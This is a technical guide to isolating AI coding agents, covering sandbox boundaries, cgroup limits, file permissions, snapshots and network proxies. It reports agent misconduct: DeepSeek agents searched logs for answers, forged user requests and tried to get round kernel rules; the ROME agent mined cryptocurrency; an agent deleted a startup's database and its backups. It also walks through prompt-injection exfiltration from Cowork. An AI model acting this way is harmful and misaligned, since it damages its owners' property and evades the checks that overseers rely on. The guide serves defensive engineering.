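The type of boundary only partly predicts how well a product isolates code. For *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed five products on one Linux server in May 2026 with their default settings. They counted how many types of system call reached the host's kernel while the sandbox ran a data-analysis script. They also tried 28 ways of reading identifying details of the host, and checked whether a program could reach 14 kernel features that past attacks had used.

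| Product | Boundary | Types of system call reaching the host | Filter on those calls | Host details leaked, of 28 | Risky features reachable, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 62 | None | 10 | 11 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | Allows 84 types | 2 | 5 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | None | 0 | 11 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 | Allows 55 types | 0 | 7 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | On 32 of 33 threads | 1 | 12 |

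The sandboxes rank as expected on system calls and leaks, with the container worst and the microVMs best. The order is different for risky features, where Arrakis does worst, partly because its default image lets ordinary programs in the guest use the processor's virtualisation features, which few agents need. A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, and a short list of system calls doesn't indicate how many bugs are in the code that handles them.

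Daytona's result also makes containers in general look worse than they are, because Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that switches off Docker's standard seccomp filter. An operator can't restore the filter without changing Daytona's source code.

Outdated components can also undermine a well-designed sandbox. Developers of the underlying isolation software usually had a fix ready on the day a flaw became public, but products built on it took between zero and more than 471 days to adopt new versions. The self-hosted version of E2B used a copy of Firecracker that had not been updated for 399 days. An agent could read the public description of a flaw fixed during that time and exploit it in the old copy. Someone choosing a sandbox should therefore check its default settings and the age of its components as well as its type.

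### Graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) complicate all these boundaries. A GPU has its own memory, runs its own programs and depends on a large driver, the software the kernel uses to control it. A sandbox with direct access to the GPU can send requests to that driver, so the agent's code might exploit a flaw in the driver to escape. Giving each sandbox a whole GPU avoids sharing, but GPUs are expensive and most agents would leave them idle most of the time.

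Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek uses Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature to divide one GPU into isolated parts. Each speed test gets its own part, while several tasks that don't depend on exact timing can share one. DeepSeek compiles code on CPUs and sends only the finished program to the GPU. To save time, it runs these tasks in containers that it prepares in advance and reuses after what it calls best-effort cleanup. Something from one task might therefore remain for the next, so the arrangement suits short tasks that need little isolation.

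A safer general design keeps the agent on a machine without a GPU and lets it submit jobs through a narrow interface. DeepSeek similarly keeps its training GPUs and its sandboxes on isolated networks, and a single gateway carries all requests between them.

### What the main products use

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Boundary | Where the harness runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor | Anthropic's servers |
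| Claude Code | User's computer | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Outside the sandbox |
| Claude Cowork | User's computer | Full virtual machine, using Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor | Outside, originally inside |
| Codex | User's computer | Operating-system restrictions | Outside the sandbox |
| Docker Sandboxes | User's computer or Docker's cloud | MicroVM | Inside the sandbox |

Anthropic chose its boundaries partly based on who would use each product. Claude Code's typical user is a developer who can read a shell command and judge whether to allow it. Cowork's users often can't, so Anthropic wanted a fixed boundary that didn't rely on their approval. In claude.ai, the main concern is protecting Anthropic's servers and protecting customers from one another.

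*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven harnesses as of July 2026. Codex combined operating-system sandboxes for three platforms with policy rules and a model that reviews requests for approval. At the other extreme, Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, had no safety controls except limits on cost and the number of steps.

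Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that its sandboxes give the agent administrator rights inside the microVM because they rely on the hypervisor, rather than the agent's account, to contain it. Each microVM also has its own Docker Engine, the program that builds and runs containers. If the agent could send commands to the host's engine, it would have full access to the user's environment. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that the hosted version also uses microVMs.

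*Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the coding agents Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had built-in sandboxes by October 2026. But in an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited them through professional contacts and university groups, so the figure may not hold more widely. Respondents who had tried sandboxes complained about setting them up and sharing files with them, which suggests that a slightly weaker sandbox that people leave on may protect them better than a strong one they avoid.

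The security engineer Kingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, thinks ready-made sandboxing products may be enough for coding agents on a developer's machine, but that tests of hacking ability need a custom environment with several layers of control. Anthropic has found gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors dependable across its products, but its most consequential failure was in a proxy it had written itself. For an ordinary coding agent, checking the software around the boundary may be a better use of time than moving to a stronger boundary.

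### Running the harness inside or outside the boundary

Claude Cowork has tried running its harness both inside and outside the virtual machine. In the first version, the harness ran inside with the agent's code, and no program outside could grant the agent an exception. Claude Code's harness sits outside the sandbox and decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions, so a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can lead it to run a command without them.

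But if the virtual machine failed to start, the sealed version of Cowork stopped working entirely, and Claude couldn't tell the user what was wrong. Anthropic therefore moved the harness onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts which files and connections the agent's code can use.

The harness, however, now handles untrusted material outside the boundary. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a project. The harness was processing the project's files as it started up, and in the most direct case it ran an attacker's commands. Anthropic changed the harness to wait for the user's consent.

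DeepSeek moved its harness in the opposite direction, into a sandbox, also for reliability. The harness used to run as part of the training job on the GPU servers, so its progress was lost when the scheduler interrupted that job, even though the sandbox survived. A separate container now manages the harness, and an interrupted training job can reconnect and carry on.

Putting components inside the boundary lets the agent tamper with them. DeepSeek's agents searched the platform's logs inside their sandboxes for leftover answers to their tasks, and tried to forge requests from the user. DeepSeek responded with kernel rules that protect these files and channels even from an agent with administrator rights. One agent then tried to get around the new rules and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down.

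Running the harness inside or outside the sandbox can work if the agent can't reach the parts that enforce the limits. Docker runs the agent inside a microVM but keeps the proxy that controls network access and supplies credentials on the host. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents tools that leave the harness outside and send every command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi to a separate Linux sandbox, which can access only the folders and network addresses the user has allowed.

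Neither arrangement automatically covers local MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to other software. Cowork and Docker Sandboxes both run these servers directly on the host. Anthropic moved Cowork's servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine changed, and sometimes needed to reach other programs on the host. With Docker Sandboxes, a local MCP server that starts a container uses the host's Docker Engine, outside the microVM.

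### Limits on computing resources

A script can do damage without crossing any boundary if it uses up the machine's resources. On Linux, the usual tool against this is control groups (cgroups), a kernel feature that measures and caps what a group of processes consumes. A complete set of limits covers the following:

- **Processor time.** Agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested, on average. Operators therefore put many on one machine, where a burst of work in one can slow the others. In DeepSeek's test, competition for the same processor cores slowed urgent tasks by 45.2%, and scheduling rules that kept less urgent work off those cores reduced this to 17.3%.
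- **Memory.** With cgroups, the kernel enforces the limit as programs take memory. Sandlock does without cgroups and adds up the memory that programs request, which is enough for accidents but weaker against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel.
- **Number of processes.** A program that keeps starting copies of itself can freeze a machine. In the May 2026 comparison, gVisor ran with a limit on processes, whereas Daytona set none and gave operators no setting to add one.
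- **Disk space, including logs.** One of DeepSeek's agents ran a command that prints text endlessly. The platform dutifully recorded the output, which grew to tens of gigabytes.
- **Run time.** Half of DeepSeek's containers finish within 17.4 minutes, but the longest-running 1% last more than three hours. A limit of several hours would interrupt little useful work and would still stop a forgotten agent.
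- **Money.** This covers paid calls to models, rented machines and anything else the agent can buy.

Limits on a single sandbox aren't enough if the agent can start more of them. DeepSeek lets agents create sub-projects and give each a part of their own quota, but the sub-projects can never receive more than the parent has.

Agents have already used computing power for purposes nobody gave them. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent model, on Alibaba Cloud's servers. During training, the cloud firewall reported attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred, and their times matched particular training episodes. The logs showed that the agent had issued the commands responsible, which weren't part of any task it had been given.

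The agent had diverted GPU capacity to mining, which slowed the training and raised its cost. It had also opened a connection that gave an outside computer a way in. The team responded by building training examples that teach the model to avoid such behaviour. A cap on GPU time would have limited the loss but not prevented the mining, because training needs GPUs and the cap applies regardless of what they compute. The restrictions on outbound traffic should have blocked the connection, but the team first learned of it from the firewall's alerts.

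### The largest possible bill

The designer can work out the worst bill from the permissions alone. Let *T* be the number of hours before someone stops the agent, *n* the number of machines it can rent, *c* the hourly price of each, *r* the number of model calls it can make per hour, and *m* the highest price of one call. Then

largest bill = *T* × (*n* × *c* + *r* × *m*)

Suppose a company's cloud account allows 100 GPU machines at £3 an hour, and the agent can make 2,000 model calls an hour at up to £0.50 each (the prices are invented). Someone starts the agent at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody checks it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. The largest possible bill is 63 × (£300 + £1,000), or £81,900.

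Now suppose the company allows two machines, a run of four hours and £50 of model calls. The machines can cost £24 and the calls £50, so the largest bill should be £74. Several ordinary oversights can make it larger:

- If the spending meter updates every 15 minutes, the agent can make another 500 calls after reaching its limit, which cost up to £250. The proxy that relays the calls can prevent this by setting aside the highest possible price of each call before sending it.
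- If the time limit stops the agent's sandbox but not the machines it rented, those machines run for another 59 hours and cost £354.
- If the agent, or a scheduler, can start a new run whenever one ends, the weekend has room for 15 full runs and one of three hours. Together they can cost £1,178.

A £100 limit on the whole account for the weekend would cover all three cases, as long as the provider refuses further spending once the limit is reached and shuts down machines that are still running. An email alert wouldn't be enough, because nobody would read it until Monday. The provider, or a proxy that the agent can't bypass, must enforce the limit, because a harness such as Mini-SWE-Agent can count only the calls it makes itself. If the agent can get a key to the model service, it can write a script that makes calls the harness doesn't count.

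## Deciding which files the agent can read, change and delete

Capping an agent's computing power doesn't protect the files its owner has shared with it, because deleting a folder takes almost none. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in the code for a web shop, which she keeps in a folder on her laptop. If the agent can read the folder, the worst it can do is disclose what's there, such as a payment password in a settings file. If it can change files, it might plant code that another program later runs outside the sandbox with the developer's privileges. If it can delete files, she might lose her work, which is the only one of these harms that a backup helps with.

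Products divide these permissions differently. OpenAI's *Permissions* defines read, write and deny access for Codex, with write access including renaming and deleting. In Anthropic's Claude Cowork, the user can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-only access suits reference material such as last year's accounts. Read-write without deletion suits a folder the agent should add to, but the agent can still erase a file's contents by editing it. This setting therefore protects better against careless deletion than against a deliberate attempt to destroy work.

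### Building a restricted view of the disk

On Linux, a designer can start from an empty file tree and add only what the agent needs. Zed, the company behind a code editor with a built-in agent, points out that a completely empty tree is useless: even a command that prints "hello" fails, because the system can't find the program that does the printing. A workable view usually has four parts:

1. The operating system's programs and libraries are visible but read-only, so the agent can run a compiler but can't replace it.
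2. The workspace is writable, apart from the protected files described below.
3. A scratch folder holds temporary files, which many tools need. Claude Code creates a separate one for each user. Codex counts the computer's general temporary folder as part of the workspace, which is simpler but lets the agent change files that other programs may be using.
4. The rest of the home folder is missing, including saved passwords, cloud credentials and the keys used to log in to other computers.

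Cowork applies the same idea with a virtual machine. The agent's code can see the folder the user picked and a `.claude` settings folder, while credentials stay in the host's key store.

The designer can then add finer rules. In OpenAI's example for Codex, commands can read a minimal set of system files and write to the workspace. One settings folder inside it is read-only, and commands cannot read files whose names end in `.env`, which often hold passwords. A rule for a specific path overrides a rule for the folder around it, so the designer can block the whole Documents folder and reopen one project within it. If two rules name the same path, deny overrides write and write overrides read.

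On Linux and Windows, Codex looks for files that match file-name rules before the sandbox starts, so a designer shouldn't rely on such a rule to hide a password file that appears during the session.

### Why agents can often read the whole disk

According to Anthropic, shell commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default write only to the workspace and the scratch folder, but they can read almost the entire computer, including credential files. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to hide, so users have to name the files themselves or turn on a setting that blocks reads from their personal folders.

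The default is convenient because development tools read files from all over the disk. A build may need a compiler in one folder, a stored package in another and a settings file in the home folder. If the designer forgets to allow access to one of these, the build fails with an error that may not mention the sandbox, and a frustrated developer may switch the sandbox off.

But the same default exposes login keys, other clients' code and private documents that the agent doesn't need. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the agent could read the employee's cloud credentials even though they had nothing to do with the project. Blocking outbound connections would stop commands from uploading such files, but whatever the agent reads still goes into the next prompt. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* confirms that the model provider receives it with or without a sandbox. That may already breach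 a developer's promise not to share a client's data.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* suggests that organisations block the most sensitive locations and prevent users from overriding the block. The sandbox may read a short list of other files outside the workspace, ideally only while it starts up. Reading anything else outside the workspace needs the user's approval. If a task requires a password, a separate program can supply it without storing it in a file the agent can read.

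A read restriction also has to cover every tool. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces the sandbox's file rules on shell commands, but the built-in tool for reading files follows a separate set of permission rules. If a user blocks a file only in the sandbox's settings, that tool can still read it. A permission rule that blocks reading the file covers both the tool and shell commands, because Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox's own. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine also puts both behind the same boundary.

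Settings may also not work as documented. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, warned that as of April 2026 the agent could read almost anything on the computer, whatever the user had configured. OpenAI's newer permission rules, still in beta, are meant to limit what it can read. A user can test a restriction by putting a harmless file in a forbidden folder and asking the agent to print it.

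### Files that other programs run later

A project folder contains files that other programs run automatically. Docker lists the main kinds:

- Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs when someone saves or shares a set of changes
- instructions for the servers that test new code after a developer uploads it
- build files, which run when someone compiles or installs the project
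- editor settings, which can start tasks when someone opens the folder
- settings for coding agents, which can define commands to run at startup

An agent could plant a command in one of these files without breaking any sandbox limit, and the developer's own Git or editor would later run it outside the sandbox. Git hooks are especially easy to miss because they don't appear in Git's normal list of changes, so a developer could review every listed change and still run the agent's hook.

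Products therefore make some files read-only even though the folder around them is writable:

| Product | Files the agent's commands can't change inside the workspace |
|---|---|
| Codex | Everything in the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders |
| Zed | Everything in the `.git` folder |
| Claude Code | Git's hooks and configuration, shell startup files, editor settings and most agent settings |
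| Cursor | Git's hooks and configuration, editor settings and some agent settings |
| Docker Sandboxes, default mode | None |

In some projects, `.git` is a small file that points to the real Git folder elsewhere. Codex makes that folder read-only too, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Zed doesn't let the agent ask for permission to write to `.git`. Users can remove Claude Code's protection only by turning off file isolation altogether.

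Protecting the whole Git folder is simple, but it prevents the agent from saving its changes in Git, since Git stores them there. Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration, so the agent can still save its work. This is more useful, but the designer has to know every dangerous file in the folder. Cursor protects a Git file that isn't on Anthropic's list.

NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block writes to agents' configuration files, wherever they are, with no option to approve an exception. Only the user should be able to change these files, by editing them by hand, because commands in them often run outside the sandbox and a poisoned file in a shared project can affect everyone who copies the project. The rule also covers plain-language instruction files, since an attacker who changes one can influence the agent in every later session. Cursor is less strict and leaves its folders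 for rules, skills and custom commands writable. This lets an agent record what it has learned about a project, but an injected instruction saved there can also outlast the session.

Protection has to cover files that don't exist yet. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code's Linux sandbox: it protected one settings file only if that file existed at startup. If the file was missing, code inside the sandbox could create it, and any commands in the file would run with the user's full privileges the next time Claude Code started. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2. While a command runs, the current Linux sandbox puts an empty read-only file where the missing file would be.

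Anthropic's separate runtime for sandboxing the whole of Claude Code has a related gap on Linux. The runtime checks its list of protected files at every write on macOS, whereas on Linux it builds the list once at launch and so misses any project that the agent downloads or creates during the session. Anthropic advises users to review anything created in an unattended Linux session.

No product can protect every file that might run later, because writing programs is the agent's job. Zed gives the example of a build script, which the agent may have good reason to edit but which runs outside the sandbox when the developer builds the project in an ordinary terminal. Some editors build parts of a project automatically to analyse the code, so opening the folder may run planted code before anyone has read it. Docker tells users to review an agent's changes before using them, as they would a contribution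 from a stranger. If the developer also builds and tests the project inside the sandbox, a planted script can do much less damage before the review.

### Settings that took effect before the user trusted the project

Attackers can also put these files in a project before the agent ever sees it. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there, but for a time it acted on some of the folder's contents before it had an answer. Public advisories describe three such flaws:

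- In October 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) reported that Claude Code could run a project's code before the user accepted the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.111.
- In January 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) reported that a project's settings could cause Claude Code to send the user's Anthropic key to an attacker before the prompt appeared. Version 2.0.65 fixed it.
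- In March 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) reported that Claude Code read a project's permission settings before deciding whether to show the prompt, so a hostile project could suppress the question. Version 2.1.53 fixed it.

In each case the harness, running outside the sandbox with the user's privileges, used a stranger's file before the user had consented. A stricter sandbox around the agent's commands would not have helped, because the agent hadn't run any. In the reports up to January 2026, the common fix was to wait for the user's consent before interpreting the project's configuration, as well as before running it. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like an incoming request from the internet.

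These steps are easy to put in the wrong order, as the March advisory shows, because a harness reads many settings as it starts. Waiting also leaves the decision to a user who has probably not read the project's settings. It is safer to prevent even trusted projects from weakening the sandbox. Claude Code now ignores project settings that turn off file isolation and lets only the user or an administrator turn it off.

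### Checking where a path really leads

A symbolic link is a folder entry that redirects programs to another location, so a link inside the workspace can lead to a file in the home folder. If the sandbox checks only the link's own path, it will allow access to that file because the path is inside the workspace. The sandbox therefore has to follow every link first and apply its rules to the final location. Anthropic mentions having to avoid this problem when designing Cowork's file modes.

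The sandbox also has to make sure the location it checked is the one it opens. Zed describes the risk that a link changes after a user approves a folder but before the sandbox makes it available. The gap is usually a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Zed's sandbox detects the change and refuses to run the command.

Hard links are more difficult to handle than symbolic links because a hard link is a second name for the same file, with no redirection to follow. Docker warns that if a file in the workspace also has a hard link elsewhere, an agent with write access can change the file under both names. Giving the agent a separate copy of the project avoids this problem.

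### Direct mount, clone or overlay

The designer also chooses whether the agent works on the original files or on a copy. Docker Sandboxes offers both. By default, it mounts the current folder directly and the agent can read, change or delete anything in it, according to Docker's *Default security posture*. Each edit appears on the host at once, so a developer can watch the work in her editor.

In Docker's clone mode, the virtual machine can read the original project but not change it, so the agent can't add a hook to the developer's Git folder or delete her unsaved work. The agent works on its own copy, and the developer fetches the results through Git. Fetching leaves her files unchanged, so she can review the changes before merging them.

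Clone mode doesn't keep the project private, however, because the agent has a read-only view of the entire folder, including password files that the developer has told Git to ignore. To protect secrets, the developer has to store them outside the folder or create a sandbox with no host project and give it only the files it needs.

An overlay gives a similar result for folders that aren't Git projects. The sandbox places an empty writable layer on top of the read-only original folder. When a program changes a file, the system copies it into the writable layer and changes the copy. When a program deletes a file, the system adds a marker to that layer that hides the original file. The folder behaves normally for the agent. The user can copy the changes she wants into the original folder or discard the layer.

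| Arrangement | When the agent's changes reach the original | What is lost if the agent deletes everything it can |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mount | Immediately | All work since the last backup |
| Clone | When the user merges them | The agent's work that the user hasn't fetched |
| Overlay | When the user copies them | The agent's work that the user hasn't copied |

For unattended work, a clone or an overlay is usually better. The developer has to collect the results at the end, and they can be lost if someone deletes the sandbox first. A direct mount is reasonable when the developer is watching and has a recent backup.

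### Snapshots and recovery

If the agent has to change the original files, the owner can take snapshots, which are saved copies of the folder at particular moments. Snapshots don't restrict the agent, but they limit how much work a deletion can destroy.

Suppose a program on the host takes a snapshot of a folder every ten minutes and stores it where the agent can't reach it. If the agent deletes files from the folder, the owner can restore the latest snapshot and lose at most ten minutes of work, whether the agent deleted one file or a million. If five people use the folder and their time costs £60 an hour each (an invented figure), ten minutes of their work is worth £50. If they all have to wait half an hour for the folder to be restored, that adds £150, making the largest loss £200.

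The ceiling assumes that each snapshot finishes almost instantly. If a snapshot takes two minutes, the agent could delete the folder just before the latest one finishes, and the owner would have to restore the previous one and lose up to 12 minutes of changes.

Snapshots can undo an agent's damage only if the system keeps them until somebody notices it. Suppose the agent deletes a folder at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. A system that takes a snapshot every ten minutes but keeps them for only 24 hours would then hold 144 snapshots, all taken after the deletion. Keeping every snapshot long enough would take about 380 of them, which can be affordable if each stores only what changed since the previous one. If the system instead keeps only the midnight snapshots after the first 24 hours, the owner has to go back to the start of Friday and loses 18 hours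 of changes.

Keeping the snapshots where the agent can't delete them matters most. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume, so a single request to the hosting company, Railway, deleted both with no confirmation step. Railway later restored the data and applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more broadly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Such a delay gives the owner time to cancel a deletion, though 48 hours wouldn't cover the 63-hour weekend.

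Some agents may also be able to delete the checkpoints that their built-in undo features rely on. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mistral Vibe saves a checkpoint of the files for each user message and that OpenCode keeps checkpoints in a hidden Git store. These checkpoints can reverse a bad edit, but neither agent has an operating-system sandbox, so a command running with the user's full privileges could delete the checkpoints along with the project.

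Snapshots are less helpful when nobody notices the damage right away. If the agent corrupts one spreadsheet on Tuesday and the team keeps working until Friday, restoring the whole folder would discard three days of good work, so the owner should restore only the spreadsheet. A snapshot also preserves anything the agent had already planted, so after an attack the owner should compare hooks, startup files and agent settings with a trusted copy before opening the restored project.

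## Restricting network connections

Restoring a snapshot can't undo a leak, but the designer can prevent leaks by hiding files from the agent and restricting egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. Each limit depends on the other. Anthropic points out that without network limits a hijacked agent could send out the owner's login keys, and without file limits it could alter the system to gain network access. Network limits also protect outsiders, such as the people and organisations that agents attacked over AISI's open internet connection.

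### From no network to full access

| Network access | Work that justifies it | Worst permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| None | Editing and testing a project whose packages are already installed | Ruin the workspace, or plant code that someone later runs elsewhere |
| Offline cache | Looking up documentation or published facts | The same, with hostile text in a stored page as an extra possible cause |
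| Short allowlist | Installing packages, or using one known service | Send everything the agent can read to a stranger's account at an approved service |
| Read-only browsing | Research on websites that nobody can list in advance | Send private data to any website |
| Full access | Tests that must reach many live systems, with their owners' consent | Publish everything the agent can read, and attack strangers' systems |

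Even an agent with no network access usually relies on a model on the provider's servers. If the harness is outside the sandbox, as in Codex, the harness calls the model and the agent's commands can stay offline. Docker Sandboxes put the harness inside, so the sandbox needs a connection to the model provider. Docker's *Local policy* describes a "Locked Down" preset that starts with no allowed destinations, but the package of settings for a particular agent can add the addresses that agent needs, so even the strictest setting may allow a few destinations.

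By default, Codex's web search returns results from an offline cache that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to hostile text, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Similarly, an agent can install software from a package mirror, which is a local copy of a public software collection, instead of from the public collection itself.

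Read-only browsing restricts what an agent can do on a website. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for Codex's cloud service that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which ask for information. It blocks types such as POST and DELETE, which normally submit or remove something. This setting would probably have stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from sending its false tip to the Philadelphia police. It doesn't stop leaks, because requesting a page sends its address to the website, and the address can contain private data. Read-only browsing is therefore best for an agent that has nothing to leak. An agent with private data is safer if it is also limited to a short allowlist of sites, and Codex lets users combine the two restrictions.

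Full access is hard to justify even for a hacking test such as AISI's, where an allowlist might have been enough for downloading tools.

### Making every connection go through the proxy

Most programs use a proxy only because a setting tells them to, and a script written by the agent can ignore that setting. The designer therefore has to close every other way out first. Suppose the agent repairing the web shop's code wants to download a package:

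1. **The sandbox has no direct route to the internet.** In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. It leads to a proxy outside the sandbox. Docker gives each microVM a separate network and sends all its outbound TCP traffic to a proxy on the host. TCP is the protocol that carries most web pages, downloads and remote logins.
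2. **The installer's request arrives at the proxy.** Docker's *Architecture* describes two routes. Agents use a forward proxy for web traffic, and Docker redirects other TCP traffic to a transparent proxy, which needs no cooperation from the program.
3. **The proxy compares the destination with its rules.** In Docker's product, a matching deny rule always wins. If there is none, a matching allow rule lets the request through. If no rule matches, the two default-deny presets block the request and ask the user for approval.
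4. **The proxy allows or refuses the connection.** If it allows the download, it connects to the package site itself and relays the reply. Otherwise the installer gets an error.

A script that ignores the proxy setting now either has its traffic redirected or can't connect. The agent can't edit the rules, even with administrator rights inside the microVM, because the proxy runs on the host.

Users can undo this protection by changing only one of two related settings. Codex on a user's own computer has separate switches for network access and the filtering proxy. If the user turns on network access but not the proxy, the agent's commands get unrestricted network access. Docker users can make a similar mistake when they move work to the cloud. Docker's *Manage cloud network policy* warns that cloud sandboxes don't copy the rules on the user's machine.

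### Traffic that needs its own rule

A rule for websites doesn't automatically cover everything else that can leave a computer. Docker's current defaults for local sandboxes treat each kind of traffic separately:

| Traffic | Default | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic, SSH remote logins and other TCP | Blocked unless a rule allows the destination | Add a rule for a host, a range of addresses or a port |
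| Name lookups (DNS) | Only through an internal resolver that applies the network rules | Change the network rules |
| UDP, which many calls and live streams use | Off | Turn on an experimental feature, then add rules |
| ICMP, the protocol behind the `ping` command | Blocked | Nothing |
| Services on the host | Unreachable at the host's usual addresses | Add a rule for `localhost` and the service's port |
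| Other sandboxes | No direct connection | Nothing |

**Name lookups.** Before a program can connect to `example.com`, it has to get the site's numerical address from a DNS server. That server may forward the request to others until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls. A lookup can therefore carry a little data out of the sandbox even if the proxy then refuses the connection. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes this gap in Docker Sandboxes, which before version 0.33.0 applied its allowlist to web connections but not to lookups. DNS was also involved in an incident at OpenAI in September 2026. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to designated, trusted servers. The strictest setting at Vercel, a cloud hosting company, blocks lookups along with all other outbound traffic.

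The owner of a domain controls which address its name leads to and can change it. The name might lead to a harmless public address when the proxy checks it and to a computer on the private network a moment later. Codex blocks names that lead to private addresses when it checks them, but OpenAI says the check can't rule out a later change. It recommends also enforcing limits at a lower layer of the network if hostile DNS is a concern. *Sandlock* looks up each approved name once, when the sandbox starts, and uses that address for the whole run. This means a long job could lose its connection if the service moves to a new address, and the user can't approve multiple names with a wildcard.

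**Private addresses and cloud metadata.** An office network may contain printers, internal websites and databases that accept any connection from inside the building. A rented cloud machine can usually reach a metadata service, which supplies information about the machine and sometimes temporary credentials for the customer's account. An agent that can reach this service might obtain credentials that the designer left out of the sandbox on purpose.

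In March 2026 Docker allowed internet access by default and blocked private networks, the host and metadata services by address, so the designer had to think of every dangerous range. The current default blocks them along with everything else, but the "Open" preset allows every TCP destination, so a user who chooses it should add deny rules for private ranges. Codex's proxy blocks private addresses by default, even when a wildcard rule would include them. To allow one, the user has to name that exact address or enable local access.

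**Local services.** Developers often run databases and test servers on their own machines without passwords, since outsiders can't normally connect to them. Docker's *Develop and test locally* explains that an agent can reach such a service only through a special host name, and only after the user allows the exact port. Allowing one test database doesn't expose the others. Unix sockets need similar care, especially the one that controls the host's Docker Engine.

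**Other protocols.** The proxy can restrict SSH connections only by destination and port, because SSH has no URL or request type that a finer rule could match.

### What a proxy can see in encrypted traffic

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind addresses that start with `https`. A proxy that relays TLS without decrypting it can see the numerical address, the amount of data, the timing and usually the host name the program is connecting to. It can't see the page requested, the data sent or the account used.

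The proxy also has to rely on a host name supplied from inside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in proxy does this, and Anthropic acknowledges that sandboxed code may be able to exploit it to reach hosts outside the allowlist. Vercel says its domain rules limit the host name a connection negotiates, but not which website on a shared server receives the request. A domain filter stops ordinary mistakes and many attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that traffic reaches only the listed domains.

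For a stronger guarantee, the proxy can decrypt the traffic. The program makes an encrypted connection to the proxy, which reads the request, applies its rules and makes a second encrypted connection to the real destination. The program accepts the connection to the proxy only if the designer has installed the proxy's certificate in the sandbox, because the proxy is posing as the destination.

The rules can then cover individual requests. Docker's *Policy concepts* describes rules that match the request type and the path, the part of a web address after the host name. A designer could let an agent read a project's list of bug reports without letting it post one. Docker's proxy checks these rules for every request instead of once per connection. But a rule that allows only certain requests adds no protection if another rule allows the whole host. The designer has to remove the broader rule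 or add rules that deny the unwanted requests. According to Docker's *Organization network access policies*, administrators can also require particular values in the query, the part of an address after the question mark.

One of NVIDIA's sandboxes also checks which program is making the connection. For example, the designer could let Git reach a code-hosting site but block a script the agent wrote from connecting to it. The agent may still be able to run Git, so the designer also needs to limit the destinations.

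Inspection has several costs:

- Some programs use their own list of trusted certificates and will refuse the proxy's.
- The proxy handles passwords and private documents in readable form, so a flaw in it can expose more.
- Someone has to find out which paths each tool needs and update the rules when the service changes.
- Some connections can't go through inspection. Docker blocks these if they need a decision on request type or path, so a tool may fail even though its request would have been acceptable.

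*Sandlock* makes HTTPS inspection optional because it requires programs in the sandbox to trust an additional certificate. Domain filtering is usually enough for a company's own documentation site, where strangers have no accounts. Inspection is more valuable for a service that lets anyone upload files.

### How data left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

A proxy correctly enforced Claude Cowork's allowlist of network destinations. The list included `api.anthropic.com`, the address programs use to call Anthropic's models, because Cowork can't function without it.

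An outside party showed Anthropic how this entry could expose a user's files. The user had shared a folder with Cowork that contained a malicious file. Hidden in the file were instructions, along with an attacker-controlled API key, a credential for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder through Anthropic's file service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist, and the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

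The attack didn't break out of the virtual machine or read anything outside the shared folder. Cowork kept the user's credentials out of the virtual machine, but that didn't help because the attacker supplied their own. Restricting request types and paths would have helped only if Cowork could do without file uploads. Where uploads are necessary, the proxy has to check whose account will receive them.

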